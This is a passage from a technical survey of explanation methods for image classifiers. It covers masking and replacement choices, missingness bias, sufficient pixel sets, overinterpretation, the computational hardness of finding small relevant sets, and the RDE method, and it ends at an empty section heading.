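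The result is a simplified picture rather than a heatmap. Smooth areas need very few coefficients and sharp edges need many, so an edge survives only if it matters enough to the classifier's output to justify the extra coefficients. In a photograph of a sports car, CartoonX blurred out an SUV and some dogs, which suggests that the classifier did not need them. In another case, a network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the CartoonX picture looked like a man holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues cautiously suggest that the network associated diapers with babies and with that way of holding them. This is a good hypothesis, but it rests on a person's interpretation of the picture. They did not test it by changing the photograph, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag in the horse photographs.

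The CartoonX paper also reports a numerical comparison on 100 random ImageNet photographs, in which each method's highest-ranked parts were kept and the rest randomised. When only a small share of the parts was kept, CartoonX changed the classifier's output less than the other methods did. This is encouraging, although the comparison measures something close to the quantity that CartoonX minimises.

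Kolek and colleagues later found that CartoonX left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Their successor method, ShearletX, adds a penalty on the brightness that remains in the picture. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and tilted and so can represent an edge with fewer coefficients. Kolek and colleagues proved that masking the shearlet coefficients of an idealised image with unlimited resolution cannot create edges that the original lacks.

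All these choices depend on a prediction about what readers can interpret. In the CartoonX paper, Kolek and colleagues say that an explanation should be a simplified version of the image that people can interpret, and that the parts should be chosen so that such versions need few of them. Keeping a large plain sky adds a large penalty if the penalty is on pixels, but almost none if it is on wavelet coefficients. If a classifier relied on a faint, noise-like texture across the whole photograph, CartoonX would need many coefficients to show it. Kolek and colleagues include some pictures that nobody could interpret, and concede that the network may have based its decisions on things people cannot interpret.

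The choice of image parts depends partly on what the map is for, since a doctor looking for a lesion needs a region and an engineer looking for a texture needs fine detail. Beyond that, the choice is largely a matter of taste. Experiments with readers could test the prediction, but the evidence for CartoonX consists of example pictures and distortion measurements.

### What the classifier sees in the gap

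Most methods for images have to replace a removed part with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. With half of the patches blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, the model classified a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence cannot be the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

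The bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed only slightly more than random maps would.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. An explanation method that relied on these outputs would treat the irrelevant areas as evidence for the tumour.

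| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Black or another constant colour | the classifier may react to the hole itself |
| Blur | coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Random noise | the texture is unlike any photograph |
| Pixels from other images | the combination may never occur in reality |
| Infill from a generative model | the model may restore what was removed |
| Dropping the patch inside a transformer | other types of network do not allow it |

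### Two pixels that always match

Natural-looking replacements have a drawback. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates it with a two-pixel example. Half of all images are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1), so the two pixels always match. The classifier uses only the first pixel, so f(x1, x2) = x1. The image to explain is (1, 1).

A conditional replacement draws the missing pixel only from images that match the pixels still in place. A marginal replacement draws it from all images, whatever the remaining pixel shows. The expected scores are

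| Pixels kept | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two pixels, a pixel's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second. For pixel 2, conditional replacement gives ((1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1))/2 = 1/4. Pixel 1 also gets 1/4, so the map is (1/4, 1/4), and half the credit goes to a pixel that the classifier ignores. Marginal replacement gives (1/2, 0), which correctly assigns that pixel no credit. Conditional replacement causes the same problem in a search for a small sufficient set, which could return {2} because keeping pixel 2 alone preserves the answer with certainty.

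The marginal map is right here because the classifier behaves sensibly on (1, 0) and (0, 1), two images that never occur. Suppose another classifier also scores 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), but scores A on (1, 0) and B on (0, 1). The conditional map is still (1/4, 1/4), whatever A and B are. The marginal map is

((1 + A − B)/4, (1 + B − A)/4)

The original classifier has A = 1 and B = 0. If A is 5 instead, the map becomes (3/2, −1), although the two classifiers agree on every image that can occur. Conditional replacement gives both classifiers the same map, while marginal replacement gives them different maps only because their scores differ on impossible images.

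Artificial inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks in which someone trains a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement, reasoning that a program's inputs cause its output and that one should test a cause by changing it independently of the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice "a catch-22", because conditional replacement requires another model of how the features depend on each other and marginal replacement produces unrealistic inputs.

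Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each option suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. The loan result was predictable, since marginal replacement also resets one feature while leaving the others alone. The gene result is more informative, because the aim was to learn about biology and the model was only a tool.

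Someone who wants to know what an image classifier computes should therefore lean towards being true to the model. But that doesn't justify replacing removed pixels with black squares. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so almost any change that ignores the surrounding pixels produces an unnatural image, and the map may mostly show how the classifier responds to such images.

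Generated infill keeps the image natural but brings back the problem of the matching pixels. In the CartoonX paper, Kolek and colleagues imagine a generator that always paints in a car whenever a traffic light is visible. If the mask then leaves out the car, nobody can tell whether the classifier ignored the car or the generator put it back, so they chose noise instead. Yet Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), largely the same researchers, warn in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that the classifier may never have learned sensible behaviour on unnatural inputs, and they offer generated infill as a safeguard. Both arguments are sound, which suggests that no single replacement suits every purpose.

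Transformers partly avoid this problem. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as a set of tokens, each marked with its position, so a program can leave some tokens out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network mostly kept its answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. LIME maps no longer varied with the fill colour, since there was no fill. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias at all. That seems too strong, because a network trained on complete images has not learned from incomplete sets of tokens either. The benefit also depends on dropping the tokens. The network that missed the tumour was a transformer too, but Sridhar and colleagues had blackened the patches instead.

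Another approach is to correct the classifier. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, which made its predictions much more stable. Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to the raw scores without changing the network, so that the prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the complete one. This takes little computation, and on brain scans it improved LIME and SHAP maps according to a removal test. But the map then describes the corrected classifier rather than the original. The correction is also fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour itself and "healthy" would be reasonable.

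Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by how far masking shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. This can rule out a replacement that makes the classifier predict "crossword puzzle" for every image. Whether the map should be true to the model or to the data depends on its purpose. The choice among the remaining replacements is often a matter of taste. Kolek and colleagues, for example, preferred noise to a zero fill for CartoonX because the resulting pictures looked "much more meaningful".

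### A checklist for stating the choices

Sarpong and Commey's call for researchers to report such choices comes with a checklist, published in July 2026, for studies that use additive attributions. It asks for

1. the model and the exact output, such as a raw score or a probability
2. the parts, and any clipping, smoothing or recolouring of the map before display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
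4. what the absence of a part means
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. the approximation error, the number of samples and the random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation check like that of Adebayo and colleagues
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply.

Their example for an image classifier specifies, in only a few lines, integrated gradients for the raw score of ResNet-50's predicted class. The method attributes that score to single pixels, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and following a straight line to the original in 200 steps. Another researcher could recompute the map from this description.

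The first four items cover most of the information missing from this kind of map. But researchers using the list only have to state their choices, not give reasons for them. The example gives no reason for using the raw score, for instance. A contrast such as "sports car and not convertible" would fit under the first item, but a researcher who never thought of an alternative class could fill in all ten items without noticing that the contrast was missing.

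## Asking for a small set of pixels that suffices

Defining relevance as a sufficient set of pixels seems to avoid one item on that checklist, choosing a replacement for removed pixels. A set is sufficient only if the classifier gives the same answer whatever values replace the other pixels.

### Pixels that force the answer

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proposed explaining a decision by a minimal sufficient set, called a prime-implicant explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls it a sufficient reason. It is also known as an abductive explanation, after the abductive reasoning used to compute it in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018).

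Huang and Marques-Silva define a pixel as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Without the minimality requirement, every pixel would be relevant, because the whole image is always sufficient (*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, 2026).

The three-pixel classifier showed that a sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every answer-changing set, which is a set of pixels whose change can flip the answer. A hitting set of a collection contains at least one pixel from every set in it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal answer-changing sets, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other.

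The proof is short. If S is not sufficient, some image agrees with x on S but gets a different answer, so the pixels outside S form an answer-changing set that S misses. If S is sufficient, changing only pixels outside S cannot change the answer, so S misses no answer-changing set. At the image (1, 1, 1), for example, the minimal answer-changing sets are {2} and {1, 3}. A set that hits both needs pixel 2 and one of the other two, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. It follows that a pixel belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal answer-changing set. The relevant pixels are therefore the same whether someone asks why the classifier gave its answer or how the answer could have been different.

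The guarantee can require many pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in images of 784 pixels. The minimal sufficient sets contained 64% of the pixels on average. None of the sets they printed for a 1 followed the digit's outline exactly. A 1 can lie inside the strokes of a 3, so the set has to include some pixels around the 1 to rule out a 3.

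The guarantee also has to hold for random dots and other pictures that nobody would give the classifier. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, lets the free pixels vary only within a region around the original image. This can make smaller sets sufficient, but the definition then depends on a person's choice of region.

### Keeping the answer with high probability

Macdonald and colleagues relaxed the guarantee itself. Their definition starts from a replacement distribution V, from which one draws a random image n. The random completion y keeps the pixels of x that are in S and takes the rest from n:

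y_i = x_i if pixel i is in S, and y_i = n_i otherwise

The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the classifier score:

D(S) = E[½ · (f(x) − f(y))²]

The rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set whose distortion stays within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from data compression, where rate is the amount of data stored and distortion is the error after decompression. Here the chosen pixels are the compressed image, and distortion is the error in the classifier's score, not in how the image looks.

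The distortion can also be written as

D(S) = ½ · (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ · Var[f(y)]

The distortion is small only if the average score of the completions is close to the original score and the individual scores vary little. A rise in the score counts as much as a fall, so a small set of pixels has high distortion if it makes the classifier far more confident than the complete image does.

For classifiers that answer only 0 or 1, a probability can replace the squared change. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call S delta-relevant if

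P(f(y) = f(x)) ≥ δ

where V makes each free pixel black or white with equal chance. The squared change is 0 when the answer stays the same and 1 when it flips, so its average is the probability of a flip:

D(S) = ½ · P(f(y) ≠ f(x)) = (1 − P(f(y) = f(x))) / 2

S is therefore δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. If δ = 1, the distortion must be zero. Every completion has a positive probability, so none can change the answer, and S is sufficient in the logical sense. The smallest 1-relevant sets are the smallest sufficient sets.

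This last step depends on the replacement distribution. If V always returns the same black image, a set is 1-relevant if turning every pixel outside it black leaves the classifier's output unchanged. At (1, 0, 1), even the empty set passes this test, because an all-black image also scores 0. Experiments on full-size photographs usually rely on a similarly weak test, so the sets that pass may not guarantee the same output for every way of filling in the other pixels.

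The values for two images of the three-pixel classifier, with random black or white pixels as the replacement, are

| Pixels held fixed | Chance of same answer at (1, 0, 1) | D(S) | Chance of same answer at (1, 1, 1) | D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
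| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For both images, R(0) = 2, R(1/8) = 1 and R(1/4) = 0. At (1, 0, 1), allowing more distortion shrinks the smallest set from {1, 2} to {2} and then to the empty set.

### Several sets for one image

At (1, 1, 1), both {1, 2} and {2, 3} force the answer 1. If pixels 1 and 2 are white, the switch points to a white pixel, and if pixels 2 and 3 are white, the switch makes no difference. Both sets are minimal and have two pixels each, so asking for the smallest set doesn't settle which one to show. A program that returns a single yes-or-no map has to choose by some other rule, such as the order in which it tries the pixels.

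Merging the two sets doesn't help. Their union contains all three pixels, so it doesn't show that two are enough, and their overlap, {2}, keeps the answer with probability only 3/4. Darwiche and Hirth join all the sufficient reasons with "or" and call the result the complete reason, which here is "pixel 2 is white, and pixel 1 or pixel 3 is white". The complete reason is unique, but it is a logical formula, and marking pixels as relevant or irrelevant cannot express its "or". Darwiche and Hirth also call a feature necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as pixel 2 does here. Changing only one necessary feature always flips the decision.

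For handwritten digits, the program that Ignatiev and colleagues used found different minimal sets depending on the order in which it tried to drop pixels. When it went one by one from the top left, the sets it found were concentrated in the lower part of the image. When it started with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, it found other sets for the same digit. All of these sets are correct. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest trying several orders to get explanations that people find easier to interpret, and they justify the order that spares the centre by saying that the most important information is usually there. Because this reason is an expectation about images rather than a finding about the network, they are using plausibility to choose between equally faithful maps.

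Larger networks also have several sufficient sets per image. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence with the rest of the image blurred or blanked out. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three regions were each enough for a confident answer. Their widest search found an average of 1.87 sets per photograph with no patch in common, and 4.51 if two sets could share one patch.

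These averages are hard to reconcile with a breakdown in the same paper, where 59% of the photographs have only one set even when sets could share a patch. But at least 31% still have two or more. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a related effect in some images, where a small patch is enough for the classification, yet removing it doesn't reduce the network's confidence.

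### When an extra pixel does harm

Under the logical definition, a sufficient set stays sufficient when pixels are added, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer images that could break the guarantee. The probabilistic definition lacks this property. At (1, 0, 1), fixing pixel 2 keeps the answer with probability 3/4, because the answer flips only if the switch turns black and pixel 3 is white. If pixel 3 is also fixed at white, the answer flips whenever the switch turns black, so the probability of keeping it falls to 1/2. So {2} is delta-relevant for δ = 3/4, but {2, 3} is not.

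When a partly restored image already produces the classifier's original answer, restoring one more pixel can change that answer, and restoring another can change it back. This is awkward for anyone reading the map, who would naturally assume that restoring more of the image brings the classifier closer to its original answer.

Changing the threshold δ can also produce a map that shares no pixels with the original. At (1, 1, 1), for example, {3} is one of the two smallest sets for δ = 3/4, and {1, 2} is one of the two smallest for δ = 1.

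Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of minimal set. A locally minimal set no longer suffices if any single pixel is dropped, and a subset-minimal set no longer suffices if any pixel or group of pixels is dropped. The two coincide under the logical definition but can differ under the probabilistic one, because dropping either of two pixels may push the probability below δ while dropping both leaves it at or above δ.

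Some methods assume that adding parts to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. One is *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. The paper limits its guarantee to the chosen parts, perturbation and threshold, but the assumption can fail even when all of these are fixed. For example, with black as the replacement, the empty set keeps the answer 0 at (1, 0, 1), but adding pixel 3 changes the answer to 1.

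### Why smaller should be better

Asking for a small set combines two demands that need different justifications. The first is to drop every pixel the set can do without, and the classifier's behaviour gives a reason for this. If S is minimal, letting any one of its pixels vary as well changes the answer on some image. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* argues that minimality identifies the inputs "the model actually relies on". This is slightly too strong, since at (1, 1, 1) the minimal set {1, 2} leaves out pixel 3, which could support the answer just as well as pixel 1.

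The second demand, to prefer the smallest of the minimal sets, is harder to justify. Suppose a classifier answers 1 if pixel 1 is white or if pixels 2 and 3 are both white. For an all-white image, the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Nothing in the formula makes {1} the real reason for the answer. One can argue that {1} is the classifier's more general rule, because it forces the answer for four of the eight possible images and {2, 3} for only two. However, this argument depends on weighting every image equally, and for full-size images nearly all combinations of pixel values are noise.

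Researchers have mostly justified small sets by what helps readers. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) measured an explanation's quality by the number of features in it, on the grounds that people find small explanations easier to understand. Huang and Marques-Silva invoke Occam's razor. Izza and colleagues call size arguably the most visible drawback of logical explanations and treat a δ below 1 as a way to get shorter ones. This is a concession to readers, because nothing about the classifier justifies setting δ at 0.95 rather than 0.99.

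*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that one input can have minimal sets of different sizes, but Ignatiev and colleagues found that choosing the smallest set often reduced the size only slightly. For a network that classified members of the US Congress by 16 of their votes, minimal sets contained 4.56 votes on average and smallest sets 3.46.

The size of a sufficient set also depends on the parts used to describe the image, as the example with the average and difference of two pixels showed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the logical definitions not to pixels but to concepts that people can name. This makes the sets easier to read, but they cannot show that a network relies on a pattern nobody has a name for.

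A short explanation may even be a bad sign. For one voting record, Shih and colleagues' method needed nine votes to explain a Bayesian classifier's answer. Ignatiev and colleagues needed only three to five for each of four neural networks, and suggested that the networks might generalise better. But the networks may instead have based their answers on too little evidence.

### Confident answers from meaningless pixels

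Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that image networks can be confident from very few pixels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each photograph, they replaced pixels one at a time with the average value over all images, always choosing the pixel whose replacement reduced the network's confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep the confidence at 99% or more.

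Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of the pixels in every test image. ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the complete ones. Its accuracy with a random 5% of the pixels was 10.1%, about the same as chance. Four people looked at 100 of the images with the selected pixels and were right 19.2% of the time. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

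They found the same with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a traffic light, they were in the sky. On average, 9.1% of an image was enough for 90% confidence, and the pixels were concentrated along the image borders.

One explanation is that networks behave oddly on mostly blank images. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training image. Given only the selected pixels of the test images, these networks did almost as well as ordinary networks do on complete images, with ResNet-18 classifying 95.0% correctly. Networks trained on random pixels reached only about 50%. Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset. But the original network selected the pixels by how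 much they supported its answer, so their positions alone may reveal that answer, and the comparison with random pixels cannot rule this out.

The selected pixels also depend heavily on the network. One ResNet-18 classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but another trained in the same way reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Since one image can have many sufficient sets, it is unclear how much the network relied on the selected pixels when it classified the complete image. The experiment does show that the network gives confident answers to images in which people recognise almost nothing.

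If a classifier relies on pixels that look meaningless to people, a faithful map has to look meaningless too. A person could recognise the source tag on the horse pictures and cut it out, but would find nothing to recognise in a scatter of pixels on a plain background. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to make maps match human expectations may mislead people about such classifiers.

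Two partial remedies made the sufficient sets larger. One was averaging the outputs of several networks, which also raised accuracy. The other was randomly blanking out 20% of the pixels during training and testing. This slightly lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

Later work confirms that small sets are common but makes it less clear what they mean. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by looking for small sets of pixels that kept each network's top answer when a constant value replaced all the other pixels. The sets covered 5.4% of the image on average for EVA Giant, a network with about a billion parameters, and 23% to 25% for three older Inception networks. Sets from different types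 of network overlapped little, scoring between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. Yet EVA Giant, which had small sets, was also more accurate than the Inception networks, at 89% against 80% to 84%. Kelly and colleagues also raise the possibility that its sets might be small only because it is better at classifying mostly blank images.

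The two studies found opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified ImageNet images, by about 2.6% of the image area. Both results may be right, because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the top answer stay the same. But set size is not yet a reliable sign that an answer is wrong.

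The size of the set also depends on how researchers search for it. Kelly and colleagues set the easier requirement, yet their sets for Inception v3 covered 23.9% of the image, compared with 9.1% in Carter and colleagues' earlier study. Part of the gap may come from the choice of images, since a network can keep 90% confidence only on images it was already confident about. The two groups also searched differently. Carter and colleagues used the gradient to guide which pixels they removed from the complete image, while Kelly and colleagues tested combinations of larger blocks, ranked the pixels by the results and added them to a blank image in that order. Neither method guarantees the smallest set, so a large set may only mean that the search missed a smaller one.

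## Computing a small sufficient set

Trying every set of pixels is impractical even for a small image of a handwritten digit. An image of 784 pixels has 2^784 subsets, a number with 237 digits, and for each subset a program would have to consider every way of filling in the other pixels. There are better methods, but none is both fast and guaranteed to find a set close to the smallest in size for every classifier, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

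### Why no fast method always works

Wäldchen and colleagues studied black-and-white images and classifiers built from the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. A set of pixels is δ-relevant if fixing those pixels and randomizing the rest keeps the classifier's answer with probability at least δ. Given a classifier, an image and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some δ-relevant set has at most k pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1.

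An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have fast algorithms. NP is the class of problems where a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, as with a filled-in sudoku. PP contains problems about majorities, such as whether the classifier outputs 1 for more than half of all possible images. A problem is in NP^PP if a fast algorithm could check a proposed solution given the ability to instantly look up answers to PP problems. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

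The NP part of the difficulty comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part comes from checking a single candidate, which requires counting the completions that leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

Sampling mostly removes the second difficulty. Suppose a program must accept sets that keep the classifier's answer with probability 0.95 or more, must reject those at 0.90 or less, and may do either in between. It can then decide correctly more than 99% of the time by testing 4,000 random completions, whatever the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that allowing such a gap moves the problem into an easier complexity class.

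The first difficulty remains even if one accepts a set that is merely close to the smallest. Marking the whole image always works, and it uses at most d times as many pixels as the smallest non-empty set, where d is the number of pixels. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that factor is about 400, so even a guarantee that allows 400 pixels where one would do is too much to ask. (Strictly, the theorem concerns how running time grows with d and rules out nothing for a single image size.)

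### Hiding a logic puzzle in a classifier

The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. No fast algorithm for this problem is known, and one exists only if P = NP. Macdonald and colleagues turn each formula into a classifier whose smallest δ-relevant set is small if the formula can be made true and very large otherwise.

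For the formula "a and not b" with δ = 3/4, the classifier takes three pixels for a, three for b and 101 extra pixels as input. The variable a counts as true only if all three of its pixels are white, and the same goes for b. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all 101 extra pixels are white. The image to explain is all white, so the output is 1.

Fixing the three pixels for a makes a true. The pixels for b are random, so they are all white with probability 1/8, and b is false with probability 7/8. The formula is then true with probability at least 7/8, which exceeds 3/4, so three pixels are enough.

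If the formula is instead "a and not a", which is never true, the classifier outputs 1 only if all the extra pixels are white. Leaving even one of them random lowers the probability to 1/2, so a δ-relevant set needs all 101.

An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 10 would return at most 30 pixels in the first case and at least 101 in the second. We could therefore tell from its output whether the formula can be true. The full proof adds enough extra pixels to make the gap larger than whatever factor the algorithm guarantees.

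The result carries over to neural networks because a network can compute the same operations. For two pixels that are 0 or 1, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), and "not a" is 1 − a. But the result is about worst cases, in which someone has built a logic puzzle into the network. Nobody has shown that networks trained on photographs are equally hard to explain, and the theorem doesn't prevent a method from doing well on them. The theorem does mean that a method must give something up. Macdonald and colleagues gave up the guarantee. Researchers who use verifiers keep a guarantee of sufficiency but settle for a minimal set, which may be much larger than the smallest.

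### RDE: relevance by degrees

Macdonald and colleagues called their method Rate-Distortion Explanation, or RDE. Instead of choosing a set, it gives each pixel a relevance s_i between 0 and 1, so that a program can improve the map by small steps. A pixel with relevance s_i becomes a blend of its original value and noise:

y_i = s_i · x_i + (1 − s_i) · n_i

A relevance of 1 keeps the pixel and a relevance of 0 replaces it completely. The method then looks for the map that minimises

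D(s) + λ · (s_1 + … + s_d)

where D(s) is the distortion computed with the blended images and λ, as in CartoonX, is the price of relevance. A higher λ gives a sparser map.

For the three-pixel classifier and the image (1, 0, 1), with black or white noise and λ = 0.05, the best map is about (0.82, 0.92, 0). Its nonzero entries identify the minimal sufficient set {1, 2}. Setting both of these relevances to 1 would remove all distortion but give a penalty of 2 · 0.05 = 0.100, whereas the blended map's distortion and penalty add up to only 0.094. So 0.82 is not the probability that pixel 1 matters, and someone who wants a set has to choose a cut-off.

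On a real network, the difficult part is computing the distortion. It depends only on the mean and variance of the score, as the formula in the previous section showed, so RDE estimates these two numbers by passing means and variances through the network:

1. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean m_i and variance v_i for each pixel, estimated from the training images. The blended pixel then has mean s_i · x_i + (1 − s_i) · m_i and variance (1 − s_i)² · v_i.
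2. A linear layer computes weighted sums. The mean of each sum is the same weighted sum of the means, plus the layer's constant. If the inputs are uncorrelated, its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the squared weight.
3. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a normally distributed input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the output is σ · φ(μ/σ) + μ · Φ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance.
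4. The program treats the result as normally distributed again and moves on to the next layer.

For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The output is exactly 0 half the time, which is far from normal, so treating it as normal adds some error at every such layer. Macdonald and colleagues tried one version that ignores correlations within a layer and another that tracks them approximately.

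The search starts with every relevance set to 0.2. Each step computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to s and uses it to adjust the map, keeping every relevance between 0 and 1. The search stops when small adjustments no longer help, so it may not find the best map overall.

### How RDE did on digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on two networks. The first was a small convolutional network that classified the handwritten digits in MNIST with 99% accuracy. The second was VGG-16, a much larger network, which reached 93.5% accuracy after they adapted it to STL-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes.

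The competing methods were layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition (a related backward method), sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME. For each map, a program started from random noise, restored the original pixels from most to least relevant and recorded the distortion along the way. The results are averages over 50 images per collection, with 512 noise samples per digit and 64 per photograph.

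On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. For a handwritten six, RDE marked an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, the distortion again fell fastest for RDE at first, but other methods reached lower distortion once the program had restored more of the photograph.

Macdonald and colleagues explain that RDE looks for a few highly relevant pixels and isn't designed for large sets. The test probably adds to the effect. A sparse map gives many pixels a relevance at or near 0, so it contains little information about how to order them, and the test breaks ties at random.

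RDE's lead at small sizes is unsurprising, because the test measures almost the same quantity that RDE minimises, and none of the other methods is designed to minimise it. The experiment shows that RDE's approximations are good enough to find sets with low distortion. It can't show how far those sets are from the smallest ones, since nobody knows the smallest sets for these networks.

### Setting the number of pixels in advance

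The user can't tell from λ how large the map will be. Macdonald and colleagues had set λ to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for STL-10 after trying several values on one image from each collection. In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) replaced λ with a limit k on the map's total relevance, and minimised D(s) within that limit.

They used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. At each step, it computes how slightly raising each pixel's relevance would change the distortion. It then forms a target map with relevance 1 for the k pixels that would reduce the distortion most and 0 for the rest, and moves the current map part of the way towards it. If fewer than k pixels would reduce the distortion, the target includes only those. Both maps are within the budget, so any weighted average of them is too. The budget limits the total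 relevance rather than the number of relevant pixels, so a budget of 100 could still produce 200 pixels with relevance 1/2.

A map computed for one budget did well for sets of that size and less well for others, so the three researchers solved the problem for several budgets and averaged the maps. A pixel chosen under many budgets then ranks high. On STL-10, they used 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000 input values, out of 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). The averaged map beat the original RDE at every size, which largely fixes the earlier weakness with larger sets.

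They also tried to optimise the order of the pixels directly. This gave the best results on MNIST, but it needs a table with one row and one column per input value. For STL-10 the table would have about 23 billion entries, so they didn't use the method there. The budget version needs much less computation, and they report that it gives accurate maps after a few steps, which take seconds.

### Dropping pixels with a proof

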